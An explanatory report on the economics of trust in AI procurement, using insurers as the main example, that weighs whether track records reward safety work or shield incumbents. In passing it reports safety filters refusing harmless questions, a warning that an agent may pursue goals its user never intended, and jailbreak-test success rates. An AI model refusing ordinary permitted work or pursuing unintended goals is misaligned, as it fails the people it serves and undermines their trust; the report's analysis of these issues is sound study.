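# Does customer demand for proven reliability reward AI developers that invest in safety, or protect incumbents?

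## What buyers can know about reliability before they buy

A business that buys an artificial intelligence (AI) system usually can't check in advance whether it will keep working as well as it did in the sales meeting. Reliability, meaning how consistently a system does what its buyer expects under stated conditions, only becomes clear over thousands of uses. Buyers therefore rely on a supplier's track record to predict how its system will perform. This may reward AI developers for careful work, but it may also favour those that arrived first, since a company that has never sold anything has no record to show. Economists have studied the general problem of judging quality before purchase since about 1970, mostly using the examples of used cars, doctors and garages.

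### One insurer's purchase

In February 2026 the American insurer Travelers put an AI assistant on its claims line to talk to customers who call to report damage to a car. Travelers (2026) plans to extend it to other kinds of insurance and to more of the claims process. The assistant runs on OpenAI's models through an API, which means that Travelers' software sends requests to the models and Travelers pays according to how much it uses them. According to OpenAI, Travelers handled more than 1.5 million claims in a year and paid out more than $23 billion, and a single catastrophe can bring in over 100,000 claims within days.

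Before it signs, an insurer can watch a demonstration in which a caller describes a dented bumper, the assistant asks sensible questions, and a claim appears in the file. This proves that the system can do the job at least once, but it doesn't show how often the same call would go wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, written in groups of four closely related versions, and asked each model every question six times. The best five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The paper also calculated how often a model would answer all four versions correctly four times each, for sixteen right answers in all, and the same five models averaged 85.8%. Models that look alike in a demonstration can be far apart on this stricter measure. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 trailed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6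 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 points on all sixteen.

Where the errors fall matters as well. If they struck at random, a model that is right 97.8% of the time, as GPT-6.2 Astra was, would get through sixteen answers without a slip about 70% of the time (0.978 to the sixteenth power). It actually managed 92.4%, because its mistakes bunch on a few questions that it gets wrong nearly every time. That is good news for a buyer who can find those questions and bad news for one who watches a demonstration. In one group of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models stumbled on the same version, failing 78 of 108 attempts, while the other three versions together drew 11 failures. A salesman who happened to pick one of those three would have had a very good afternoon. (Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had already failed, so their error rates say little about ordinary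 office work. The gap between one try and many is the part that carries over.)

A benchmark, which is a standard set of test cases with an answer key, provides a much broader test. *InsClaimBench* (2026), from researchers at Fudan and Nanjing universities, contains 3,780 cases based on real claim materials from auto, property and health insurance. Models made the right payout decision in 74% to 80% of cases, but got both the decision and the amount right in only 48% to 73%. An insurer can use these figures to compare models and to see that they are prone to getting the amount wrong even when they make the right decision. It learns little about how a model would handle its own policies, with their own wording and exclusions, and nothing about how well a model handles phone calls.

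Answer keys also contain mistakes. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions in other software) on a well-known customer-service benchmark. They dropped 24 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. They also point out that one score from one run doesn't show whether the agent would succeed at the same task tomorrow, or if a customer worded the request differently.

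Buyers can also look at reference customers, existing clients whom the seller presents as proof. Travelers is one for OpenAI, whose page on the project gives a headline result of 90% "customer completion of claims". That figure measures how many callers got to the end, not how many of their claims the assistant recorded correctly. The insurance broker HUB International is a reference customer for Anthropic. HUB gave Anthropic's Claude to more than 20,000 employees and, according to Sellers (2026) in *The AI model insurers keep signing deals with...*, claimed an 85% rise in productivity on targeted tasks. These clients give an insurer some useful evidence, because a firm with a lot to lose was willing to endorse the product publicly. But the insurer doesn't learn the error rate, and the client may not know it either. Roughly 70% of the 123 senior managers surveyed for Yen (2026), in *Your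 enterprise customers don't know how to buy AI*, do not measure the effect of their AI tools at all.

The buyer's remaining option is to try the system on real work. *How Insurers Know When It's Time to Scale AI* (Blosfield, 2026) quotes William Steenbergen of the insurance software firm Federato, who suggests that underwriters review AI agents' decisions and that the insurer track how much reviewing they still need to do. This gives the insurer far better evidence than a sales meeting, but only after it has paid for the software and changed how its staff work.

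### Search, experience and credence goods

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson proposed sorting goods by when the buyer discovers their quality. Buyers can judge a search good by inspecting it before they pay, but can judge an experience good only by using it. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer) gives clothes and wine, respectively, as examples. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added the credence good, whose quality the buyer cannot fully judge even after use.

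Car repair is the usual example. The owner can tell that the car runs again but not whether the garage replaced an engine that needed only an adjustment, because the expert who diagnoses the fault also sells the repair (Dulleck and Kerschbamer 2006). *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, their paper, cites a Swiss study in which an average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family.

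Theorists disagree on whether competition solves this. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, sellers have reason to be honest if customers are alike, if customers are in effect committed to having the expert who diagnoses a problem also fix it, and if they can either verify what the seller did or hold it liable for an inadequate fix. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, let customers differ in how burdensome they find searching and waiting, and prove that every equilibrium in their model involves fraud. But they assume that customers ignore who the supplier is, so the proof doesn't show how a track record would affect fraud.

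An AI system has features of all three kinds. Its price is close to a search quality, since providers publish what they charge per unit of text. But Rabanser and colleagues found that the amount of computing an agent used varied a great deal between runs of the same task, so the insurer learns the cost of a finished claim by experience.

The error rate on the buyer's own tasks is an experience quality. To learn it, the insurer has to run its own claims through the system and have somebody check the results. Without those checks, the error rate becomes more like a credence quality, because a policyholder whose claim the assistant garbled may give up and never call back.

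Behaviour in rare situations is a credence quality because buyers see too few such cases to judge it. If a system handles *n* cases in a row without a failure, and those cases are independent and typical of future ones, the buyer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A flawless trial on 3,000 claims is therefore consistent with one failure in every thousand, which at Travelers' volume could mean 1,500 a year. Longer use tightens the bound for common claims but reveals very little about how the system would handle the kind of flood that comes once in forty years. The rare failures may also be the expensive ones. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the severity of agents' failures as heavy-tailed, with most benign and a few catastrophic.

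Providers let customers pay for extra reasoning, which is text that a model generates for itself before it answers. When Kelly and colleagues turned this down from the highest setting to a low one, GPT-6.2 Astra lost at least 18 points on their strict measure, while they detected no drop for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. A buyer cannot tell from correct answers alone whether it needed the expensive setting, but it can run the cheaper one and compare.

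### Moral hazard and adverse selection

Moral hazard is a seller's temptation to cut quality that buyers cannot see at the time of purchase. A model provider, a company that develops an AI model and sells access to it, could skip a round of testing or quietly answer some requests with a cheaper model, and its customers would keep paying the same price for a while. The temptation is stronger for a provider than for a winemaker because a provider can change what its customers get on any day, even after they have signed up, while a winemaker cannot alter a bottle that has been sold. Economists' best-known remedy is a reputation premium, a price far enough above cost that the seller gains more from keeping quality high than from cheating once. Jin and Kato (2005), in *Price, Quality and Reputation*, trace this idea to work by Klein and Leffler in 1981.

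Adverse selection arises even if no seller changes its behaviour. Buyers cannot tell good sellers from bad ones, so they offer both the same price, a problem George Akerlof set out in 1970. In a made-up example, a careful developer spends $10 to process a batch of claims and its work is worth $12 to an insurer, while a careless one spends $6 and its work is worth $7. An insurer that cannot tell them apart, and thinks either equally likely, will pay at most $9.50. The careful developer would lose money at that price, so it withdraws. Insurers realise that only the careless developer is left and lower their offer to $7. They end up buying the careless product, even though the careful one would have created twice the surplus. A track record, or anything else that lets the careful developer prove its quality, could make its sale possible.

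### Reliability and safety work

Safety work is research, testing and safeguards intended to stop a system from harming its users or anyone else. It partly overlaps with reliability, and much of the disagreement over what customer demand can do for safety is about how large that overlap is.

Reliability for the buyer and safety for other people sometimes coincide. Rabanser and colleagues checked customer-service agents for four kinds of violation: unauthorised changes, wrong transaction amounts, skipped identity checks, and giving in to customers who tried to get round company policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. A developer that fixes this only to please the company that bought the agent also protects the people who would have lost money.

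Reliability and safety can conflict when a safeguard gets in the buyer's way. In Kelly and colleagues' test, Anthropic's filters blocked Claude Opus 5.5 from answering on 1.6% of attempts at the harmless questions. The test counted each refusal as a failure, as an insurer would, which lowered the model's strict score from 67.4% to 63.0%. But these filters exist to prevent misuse, and the people whom misuse would hurt are mostly not customers. Harm to them is an externality, meaning that it falls on people outside the sale and isn't reflected in the price. A developer could therefore raise its reliability score by loosening its filters, while making outsiders less safe.

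A good reliability score also doesn't rule out bad aims. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent may behave consistently and accurately judge how likely it is to be right, while pursuing goals its user never intended. They define "safety" more narrowly than this report does, as how often an agent breaks its rules and how much damage results. They leave even this out of their overall reliability score, because an average would hide the harm from an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and catastrophically in the other 1%.

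### Three kinds of buyer

How much a track record counts depends on what the customer is buying and how long it must live with the choice.

Enterprise software runs a firm's accounts, payroll or claims, typically under multi-year contracts. The firm moves its data in, trains its staff and connects its other programs. All this creates switching costs, which are whatever a customer must spend or risk to change supplier. A customer is locked in when these costs keep it with a supplier it would otherwise leave. Insurers are prone to lock-in. Craig Weber of the consultancy Cognizant told Blosfield that every insurer has systems "trying desperately to work together", and that adding AI to one can disrupt others downstream.

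Industrial automation covers the controllers and robots that run factories and power plants. Buyers expect this equipment to last for decades, and a failure can injure or kill someone, so buyers can learn little about its reliability by trial and error.

Customers of AI APIs pay per use and can, in principle, leave at any time. Haridas (2026), in *Viewpoint*, urges insurers to stay independent of any single model. The insurer Travelers partnered with Anthropic the month before it launched its OpenAI-powered claim assistant (Agency Checklists, *Travelers Debuts New Open AI-Powered AI Claim Assistant*, 2026). But the products these customers buy keep changing. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was new when Kelly and colleagues were writing their test questions in the summer of 2026. Before they could run the final test that autumn, Google had retired the model and was sending requests for it to a successor.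 A customer in that position has a record for a model it can no longer use, and must decide how much to trust the company because of it.

Some people conclude that buyers' reliance on track records makes safety work profitable, because a developer with a good reputation has future sales to lose. Others think this reliance protects incumbents, the suppliers already established in a market, from pressure to improve and from entrants, who are still trying to win their first customers there. A third view is that customers pay for the reliability they notice in their own work, while the most serious risks lie outside that work.

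## The case that reputation pays for safety work

If a good reputation makes safety work profitable, developers have a reason to do it even without goodwill, provided their prices include some profit and customers notice bad work and leave. Economists have worked out fairly precisely how much profit this requires.

### The price that keeps a seller honest

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) asked when sellers would keep promises that no court could enforce. They assumed that sellers place no value on honesty, and that buyers cannot judge quality before buying but tell each other everything afterwards. A seller that cheats one customer therefore loses all of them by the next period.

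Even this perfect gossip is not enough to keep sellers honest. Competition pushes the price of good work down to its cost, so a seller makes no profit on good work and loses nothing when its customers leave. The seller therefore cheats, and buyers who expect this refuse to pay for quality.

The remedy is the reputation premium. The economist Eric Rasmusen (2012) formalizes the argument in *Leveraging of Reputation through Umbrella Branding*. In his model, good work costs the seller *H* per period, careless work costs *L*, the price is *p*, the interest rate per period is *r*, and the buyer pays at the end of each period.

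- An honest seller earns *p* − *H* every period for ever, which is worth (*p* − *H*)/*r* today.
- A cheat earns the larger sum *p* − *L* once and then nothing, which is worth (*p* − *L*)/(1 + *r*) today.
- Honesty pays if (*p* − *H*)/*r* ≥ (*p* − *L*)/(1 + *r*).
- Multiplying both sides by *r*(1 + *r*) gives (1 + *r*)(*p* − *H*) ≥ *r*(*p* − *L*), which simplifies to *p* ≥ *H* + *r*(*H* − *L*).

The reputation premium is therefore *r*(*H* − *L*), or one period's interest on the money that cheating would save. Klein and Leffler compare it to "protection money" that customers pay to get what they were promised.

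In the example of the two made-up developers processing an insurer's claims, a batch costs $10 to process carefully and $6 carelessly. At 10% interest per period, the premium is 10% of the $4 saved by careless work, or 40 cents, so the price is $10.40. An honest developer earns 40 cents a period forever, which is worth $4 today. A developer that cheats earns $4.40 once, at the end of one period, which is also worth $4 today, so it gains nothing by cheating.

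Forty cents is a small premium, but it assumes that customers always catch a cheat. Klein and Leffler note that the premium must rise if word spreads less perfectly, and a small change to the algebra shows by how much. Let *d* be the chance that customers catch a cheating seller in any one period. Cheating for one period saves *H* − *L*, but with probability *d* the seller loses its future honest business, worth (*p* − *H*)/*r*. Honesty pays if *d*(*p* − *H*)/*r* ≥ *H* − *L*, so the premium becomes *r*(*H* − *L*)/*d*. The same condition applies to a seller that plans to keep cheating until somebody notices.

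If *d* is 0.05, cheating lasts 20 periods on average and the premium rises from 40 cents to $8. A price of $10.40 would no longer deter cheating, because a developer that cheated until caught could expect profits worth about $29 today, compared with $4 for an honest developer.

The insurer would not pay $18 at the values in the earlier example, where careful work was worth $12 to it and careless work $7. It can always buy openly careless work at cost, for $6, and come out $1 ahead, so it would pay at most $11 for careful work.

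| Chance of catching a cheat in a period | Premium | Price of careful work | Insurer's gain from buying it |
|--|--|--|--|
| 100% | $0.40 | $10.40 | $1.60 |
| 40% | $1.00 | $11.00 | $1.00 |
| 10% | $4.00 | $14.00 | −$2.00 |
| 5% | $8.00 | $18.00 | −$6.00 |

If the chance of detection is below 40%, the market for careful work disappears, even though the insurer wants it and would pay more than it costs to produce. Klein and Leffler recognize that the price needed to keep sellers honest may be more than the quality is worth to anyone. Reputation can therefore reward an AI developer for work on failures that customers soon notice, but it offers little reward for work on rare failures, which a buyer might not see in years of use.

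### What the threat depends on

Faster detection greatly reduces the premium. At 10% annual interest, if customers always catch cheating within a month instead of a year, the premium on a monthly batch is about 3 cents. Even crude checks before purchase can reduce the premium. Suppose a trial run screens out the $6 job, and the cheapest work that can pass costs $9. With a 5% chance of detection, the premium drops from $8 to $2. A benchmark that screens out the worst systems can therefore be useful to an honest developer even if it doesn't rank the best ones correctly.

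The seller must also expect repeat business. If everybody knows which period will be the last, the seller will cheat in it, because there are no later sales to lose. Buyers therefore won't pay for quality in that period, which leaves the seller with nothing to lose by cheating in the one before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Klein and Leffler point out that an uncertain end date avoids this. But the chance that sales will end still raises the premium needed to keep the seller honest. If there is a one-in-five chance at the end of each period that a rival's better model will take all the customers, however honest the seller has been, the 40-cent premium becomes $1.50.

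Growth, by contrast, strengthens the incentive to protect a reputation, because a growing firm has more future sales to lose. Anthropic was on track for annualised revenue of almost $10 billion by the end of 2025, more than ten times what it generated in 2024 (Kahn, 2025, *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*). A company growing that fast would be foolish to risk its reputation to save the cost of a few weeks' testing.

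Reputation rewards safety work only if customers blame the right supplier. When they can't tell whose product failed, Klein and Leffler observe, the lost sales fall on the whole industry and no single firm has much reason to take care. This is a problem with AI. If the Travelers assistant garbles a claim, the fault may lie in OpenAI's model, in the instructions Travelers wrote for it, or in the older software that files the result. Travelers' engineers may be able to find out which, but the policyholder can't.

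For reputation to discipline a seller, customers who discover that it has cut corners must also leave. If switching costs keep half of them in place, the seller loses only half as much when it is caught, and the price premium needed to deter it from cutting corners doubles.

Companies often sell several products under one name, and Rasmusen mainly studies how buyers let down by one may drop the others. An insurer may have no stake in whether a developer's consumer chatbot gives a teenager dangerous advice. But if a scandal over the chatbot would lead insurers to cancel the claims assistants they buy from the same developer, the developer's insurance revenue depends on how the chatbot behaves. This is probably the best way for customers' narrow demand for reliability to improve safety for other people.

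It has an awkward limit. Rasmusen shows that competitive firms cannot stretch a reputation in this way, because each product earns just enough to keep the seller honest about that product, with nothing to spare as security for another. A firm with a monopoly on at least one product can. The wider kind of safety incentive may therefore be strongest where competition is weakest. (The premium also has a cost for newcomers, who may have to spend heavily on a name before their first sale.)

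### An experiment with watermelons

Sellers have to build a reputation before they have one worth keeping, and buyers whom other sellers have often let down may not give a new seller the chance. Bai (2025), in *Melons as Lemons*, tested this at fruit stalls in Shijiazhuang, China, in the summer of 2014.

Watermelons are experience goods, since sweet and bland ones look nearly identical until they are cut open. Bai measured 300 of them from 30 stalls with a sweetness meter. About 30% scored low enough to taste plain, 27% were sweet, and most of the variation was within stalls. Sellers could pick out the sweeter ones with some success, while shoppers did no better than chance. Households said they would pay 28% more on average for premium melons. Yet stalls sold one mixed pile at one price, and 98% of households said no local seller was consistently better than the rest.

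Bai recruited 60 watermelon sellers in 60 separate markets. All agreed to offer a premium pile and a normal pile for two weeks, after which they could sell however they liked. In 40 of the markets, Bai's team labelled the premium melons every morning for free. In some of these the label was a cheap sticker with the words "premium watermelon", and in others a laser machine that cost about $8,000 cut the same words into the rind. The sellers decided which melons to label. Half of the sellers in each group could also earn a weekly bonus, about equal to a day's profit, if spot checks found their premium melons sweet enough. In the sixth week the team withdrew the bonus without warning.

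Sellers with no label went back to a single pile almost as soon as they were allowed to. Sellers with the laser label offered premium melons about half a degree sweeter than those of sellers with the sticker, a difference that is easy to taste. Laser sellers also earned 30–40% more than sellers with no label, while sticker sellers earned no more than sellers with no label. The profit figure comes from only about 30 people, the sellers without a bonus, and Bai's small-sample checks leave it less certain than the sweetness result. After the bonus ended, laser sellers kept their quality up, while sticker sellers let theirs fall.

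Shoppers' initial beliefs seem to explain the difference. They had seen plenty of fake quality stickers, and most of those Bai surveyed considered the laser more credible because it was expensive and hard to forge. They didn't know that the sellers got it for free. In the laser markets, a household that had bought one good melon was 52 percentage points more likely to come back than a household that had bought a bad one. In the sticker markets, the gap was under 5 points. Bai estimates that shoppers initially gave a laser seller a 24% chance of being skilled, and a sticker seller 4%. One good melon raised these to about 40% and 9%. An honest seller with a sticker could have sold sweet melons for several summers before many people believed the sticker.

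A year later, with the machines gone, none of the 57 sellers the team could find was still sorting melons. One stall would have needed nearly 12 years to pay off the machine. Bai suspects that shoppers had credited the laser brand rather than the seller, which is again the problem of tracing quality to the right supplier. The seed company that invented the machine later sold laser-branded melons in several cities.

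AI developers look more like the seed company than the stalls because they can spread the cost of proving their quality over a huge number of customers, which supports the argument that reputation pays for safety work. But Bai's shoppers learned how good each melon was when they ate it, whereas an insurer gets feedback that clear on only some of its claims.

### Anthropic's race to the top

Anthropic has argued for this view more openly than any other AI company. Its founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it was putting commercial products ahead of safety, so they had an interest in showing that the two were compatible.

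In a "race to the top", companies have incentives to strengthen their safeguards instead of weakening them. Anthropic (2026) used the phrase to explain what it had hoped to achieve with its Responsible Scaling Policy, voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks first published in September 2023. Some of this happened. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 companies that have followed Anthropic. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require such documents.

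That sequence does not involve customers, however. Rivals may have followed Anthropic to please governments or their own staff, and publishing a framework does not make a model safe. Anthropic found the safeguards it has introduced so far affordable, but says that those it once envisaged for more capable models might be impossible without collective action. The third version of its policy, from February 2026, therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. GovAI worries that other companies will use this as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

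A more commercial version of the argument is that safety research helps developers make models that companies want to buy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Kahn that "businesses value trust and reliability" and described "synergies" between the two goals. Speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations, he called AI models "very unpredictable" and said that making them reliable is very difficult. The link between safety and reliability is technically plausible, because a method that makes a model follow its instructions more closely should help a customer such as an insurer and also help prevent some kinds of harm. Amodei adds that selling to businesses gives a developer better incentives than selling to consumers, because companies that depend on people's attention are tempted to make their products addictive.

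The technology news site VentureBeat takes the claim furthest. It argues that businesses prefer Anthropic's Claude because it is more predictable than its rivals, not because it is smarter, and that the tools Anthropic uses to look for deception inside a model also catch inconsistent behaviour. Some buyers do appear to have rewarded Anthropic's safety work with their money. An engineering director at the security company Palo Alto Networks told VentureBeat that Anthropic had prioritised safety and security "a lot more" than other developers. A Salesforce executive told Kahn that customers in finance and health care had pushed his company towards Anthropic because they felt its model was more secure.

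It is much less clear how many others did so. Kahn writes that Claude won business customers largely because it was better at the tasks they cared about, above all coding. The design company Figma chose it for the code it produced, and Microsoft for its handling of spreadsheets and presentations. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes Anthropic's lead mostly to its early focus on business customers and suggests that the lead may not last. VentureBeat supports its claim about predictability with customers' impressions and sales figures, but does not measure how consistently the rival models behave. Kelly and colleagues measured consistency in newer models and found Claude Opus 5.5 well behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If businesses choose models for their predictability, Anthropic should lose customers over a gap like that.

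It is also hard to tell whether Anthropic earns a reputation premium. Kahn reported in December 2025 that rival models were considerably cheaper than Claude, and that most businesses would pay extra for even a slight gain in accuracy on essential tasks. Claude's higher price could reflect trust or just a more capable product. Klein and Leffler warn that a high price may also just reflect high costs. Anthropic was heading for a year in which it would spend $2.8 billion more cash than it took in, and it expected to break even in 2028, so the profits it would lose by cheating were still mostly forecasts.

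Amodei has complained of "an incredible amount of commercial pressure", and said that Anthropic makes this "even harder for ourselves because we have all this safety stuff we do" (Fortune, 2025). This is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety sells itself, but it fits Klein and Leffler's model rather well. In that model, an honest seller bears the extra cost in every period and is rewarded only by staying in business.

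### Crash tests and seat belts

Supporters of the argument compare AI with cars. "No one says, 'We want a less safe product,'" Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told WIRED in *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*. She likened Anthropic's reports on its models' limits and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) to a carmaker publishing its crash tests. Footage of a dummy flying through a windscreen is alarming, but a buyer who learns that the company then fixed the car may trust it more.

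Bai's distinction between laser-cut labels, which are hard to fake, and stickers, which are easy to fake, also applies to these reports. Length is easy to imitate because any company can write a long document, though VentureBeat emphasises that Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.5 ran to 153 pages and OpenAI's on GPT-5 to 60. The test results are a more promising signal. Anthropic published how often attackers succeeded when they could try 200 times, whereas OpenAI gave results for single attempts. Publishing the longer test is informative because a developer with weak defences would find the results embarrassing.

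Volvo is the favourite historical example. In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) recounts how the company introduced the three-point seat belt in 1959 and let competitors use the design, at a time when the industry believed that safety didn't sell. American law did not require seat belts in new cars until 1968. Volvo became one of the best-known car brands.

Arbel says that Volvo's bet on the seat belt paid off but gives no sales figures, and because rivals were free to copy the belt, any lasting advantage must have come from Volvo's name. Arbel also reports that Ford gained no edge from a 1956 safety campaign, championed by its executive Robert McNamara, that offered seat belts for $9. "McNamara is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars," Henry Ford II reportedly grumbled. Bai's results on the slow growth of trust suggest that Ford may have given up too soon. Volvo's example also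 did not by itself put belts in every American car, and a law requiring them came only nine years later.

Airlines went further and stopped talking about safety. According to Fortune (2026), they avoided advertisements showing mountains, night flights, open water or maintenance work, because each might make people think of a crash. Pan Am was an exception in the 1980s, when it ran a campaign to reassure passengers about hijackings and bombs. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed one of its aircraft over Lockerbie and killed 270 people, and one aviation security expert says this persuaded the whole industry to drop the word "safe". An airline can still lose passengers after a crash, so it has reason to take care even if it never mentions safety. But if no airline talks about safety, passengers have little basis for paying more to fly with the most careful one.

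Arbel doesn't think the market alone will reward safety enough either. He uses the Volvo story to argue for tax credits and government contracts that reward safer AI. These would also reward properties that he says markets may not fully price in, such as safeguards against misuse by autonomous systems.

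## The case that a required track record keeps newcomers out

Developers that customers already trust can charge a reputation premium. A newcomer may work just as carefully, but until customers trust it, it has to sell that work at the prices buyers pay for careless work. It is sensible for an insurer to require a track record, but if every insurer does, even a better and cheaper newcomer may never get the customers it needs to prove itself.

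### Paying to become trusted

Klein and Leffler's model explains why an established seller stays honest. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, added an account of how the seller became established, arguing that the premium also repays the seller for what it spent building its reputation. The working-paper version, Shapiro (1980), *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, gives the full reasoning.

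Buyers in this model judge each seller by the quality it delivered in the previous period. They have seen nothing from a newcomer, so they pay it only *L*, the price of the worst work on the market. If they paid more, any firm could enter, sell bad work for one period and leave with a profit. A newcomer that does careful work, which costs *H* to produce, loses *H* − *L* in its first period. It then earns a premium of *r*(*H* − *L*) in every later period, which at an interest rate of *r* is just enough to repay that loss. If the premium were lower, established sellers would be tempted to sell bad work at the high price, and if it were higher, more firms would enter.

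In the running example, the newcomer charges $6 for a batch of claims that costs it $10 to process. The 40-cent premium it earns afterwards is worth just enough to repay the $4 loss.

A newcomer loses more when quality is hard to see. Suppose that in each period customers have only a probability *d* of finding out how good a supplier's work is. The newcomer loses *H* − *L* per batch until they find out, which takes 1/*d* periods on average. Ignoring interest, its expected loss is (*H* − *L*)/*d* for each batch per period that it hopes to keep selling. The last column of the table shows how much smaller this loss is if a trial run screens out any work that costs less than $9 to do.

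| Chance that customers discover quality in a period | Newcomer's expected loss | Loss if a trial screens out the worst work |
|--|--|--|
| 100% | $4 | $1.00 |
| 40% | $10 | $2.50 |
| 10% | $40 | $10.00 |
| 5% | $80 | $20.00 |

A start-up that wants to process 100,000 batches a period would have to lose about $400,000 if customers always noticed good work at once, and about $8 million if they had a one-in-twenty chance of noticing. The barrier is therefore highest where failures are hardest to see. (The insurer in the example would refuse to pay the premium that goes with the $40 and $80 losses, so those figures apply only to buyers with more at stake.)

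Shapiro concluded that reputation need not keep newcomers out. Established sellers once took the same loss, so no seller earns more than a normal return over its whole life. He allowed that the first firm might have an advantage in other models. His argument assumes that a newcomer can raise $8 million on the same terms as an established firm. That is a strong assumption, because investors may find it as hard as insurers do to tell a careful start-up from a careless one.

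His model also implies that an established seller's reputation loses value when buyers learn faster or when the minimum quality on the market rises. In the bottom row of the table, the trial that cuts a newcomer's loss from $80 to $20 also cuts the value of an incumbent's reputation by $60. An incumbent could therefore have reason to oppose a good public test that it would easily pass.

In a second version of the model, sellers also choose how much to sell. The premium keeps the price above cost, so each trusted seller grows past its most efficient size, and the market ends up with too few sellers, each producing too much. Shapiro had to assume here that reputations change faster for sellers with more sales. Otherwise a firm could build a reputation with one good item and then sell many bad ones. An insurer has the same reason not to trust a supplier with a million claims after a pilot on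 only fifty.

### Why latecomers may pay more than pioneers

In Shapiro's model, a supplier pays the same amount to enter the market whether it is the first or the tenth, but three other economists found reasons why later entrants might pay more.

One is that the first supplier doesn't have to compete with a proven rival. Schmalensee (1980), in *Product differentiation advantages of pioneering brands*, considered buyers who are unsure whether any new brand will work. Once the first brand has satisfied them, they judge every later one against it. Suppose an insurer that processes claims by hand thinks its first AI supplier is as likely to be careful as careless, rather than assuming the worst as Shapiro's buyers do. Careful work is worth $12 a batch to the insurer and careless work $7, so it will pay up to $9.50 to try the supplier. At that price, a careful pioneer loses 50 cents a batch until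 it has proved itself. It then charges $10.40, which leaves the insurer $1.60 a batch better off than it was without AI.

A second supplier arrives that is just as careful and faces the same even odds. The insurer already gains $1.60 from the first supplier, so it will pay the second at most $7.90. The second therefore loses $2.10 a batch only because it arrived later. However, Schmalensee takes buyers' doubts as given and doesn't ask whether newcomers deserve them.

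Farrell (1986), in *Moral Hazard as an Entry Barrier*, showed that rational buyers might reject a cheaper entrant because they consider what it would gain by cheating them. Say an entrant with the same costs as the incumbent offers an insurer careful work at $10.20, while the incumbent charges $10.40. If the entrant is honest, it will earn 20 cents a period, worth $2 in total today, but it can save $4 by doing the first batch carelessly. It will therefore cheat, and an insurer that works this out will turn down the lower price.

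The pioneer had less reason to cheat because it had no rival to undercut. It could expect to charge as much as $12 and earn $2 a period, and it was unlikely to risk that profit stream, worth $20, to save $4. Farrell shows more generally that an entrant's temptation to cheat grows with the benefit buyers already get from existing suppliers. The threat of an outsider entering and leaving quickly may therefore not hold down incumbents' prices, because buyers distrust firms that can do so easily.

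A newcomer with a real cost advantage can escape this trap. If it can do careful work for $9, a price of $10.20 earns it $1.20 a period, worth $12, while cheating would save it only $3. But this reassures the insurer only if it knows the newcomer's costs, and it would also have to take the start-up's word for those.

In Farrell's model, the entrant chooses whether to make a good product. Kyle Bagwell's *Informational Product Differentiation as a Barrier to Entry* (1990) instead uses a signalling model, in which an entrant knows more about its product than buyers do and buyers try to infer the product's quality from the entrant's behaviour. Bagwell found that buyers' ignorance could still keep the entrant out, even under assumptions chosen to favour entry.

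Bagwell also argued that cost-based tests for predatory pricing are inappropriate in such markets. These tests are meant to detect a dominant firm selling below its own costs to drive out rivals. In the example with two careful suppliers, the incumbent would pass because it charges $10.40 for work that costs it $10, while the newcomer, forced down to $7.90, sells at a loss.

Data on real products only partly support the idea that pioneers win. In *Market Share Rewards to Pioneering Brands*, Urban and colleagues (1986) studied 82 brands in 24 categories of consumer goods and found that later entrants tended to have smaller market shares, after allowing for advertising and brand positioning. Another 47 brands in 12 other categories fitted the pattern. But data on existing brands can miss pioneers that failed. In *Pioneer Advantage*, Golder and Tellis used historical records to trace about 500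 brands in 50 categories and found that almost half of the pioneers failed. The early leaders that did well over the long run had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer.

Being first does not guarantee success, which is compatible with the theory because a pioneer whose product disappoints has a track record that works against it. Neither study measured trust directly, so neither can show how many good latecomers failed because buyers wouldn't try them.

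### Ways round the barrier

A newcomer without a track record might still win customers with a low opening price. Choi and Peitz (2016) give a simple model of this in *You Are Judged by the Company You Keep*. Sellers are either good or bad, and buyers find out which after one period. A good seller opens at a price that would just cover a bad seller's costs. A bad seller gains nothing by matching that price, because it would make no profit at first and have no customers later. Buyers can therefore infer that any seller charging it is good. The low price is worthwhile for a good seller if its later profits cover its opening loss.

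With the insurer's numbers, the newcomer's opening loss is $4. If it can charge the full $12 once it is trusted, it earns $2 a period and recovers the loss, with interest, in three periods. If an incumbent holds the newcomer's price to $10.40, the newcomer never fully recovers the loss.

Farrell is less hopeful about introductory offers. A discount costs an honest entrant and a dishonest one the same amount per sale, so it doesn't make honesty more attractive to a firm that has already decided to enter. He finds that they can reassure buyers when the scale of entry affects the incentive to provide quality, but not when the entrant has constant returns to scale, as he defines them.

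A low price also can't make up for serious harm. In Choi and Peitz's model a bad product is merely worthless. Suppose instead that careless processing did $20 of damage per batch, through lawsuits and angry policyholders. If an unknown supplier were as likely to be careless as careful, its work would be worth an average of minus $4 a batch to the insurer. To be as attractive as having no AI at all, the supplier would have to pay the insurer $4 a batch, which few start-ups plan to do. It would have to pay $5.60 to match an incumbent that leaves the insurer $1.60 better off.

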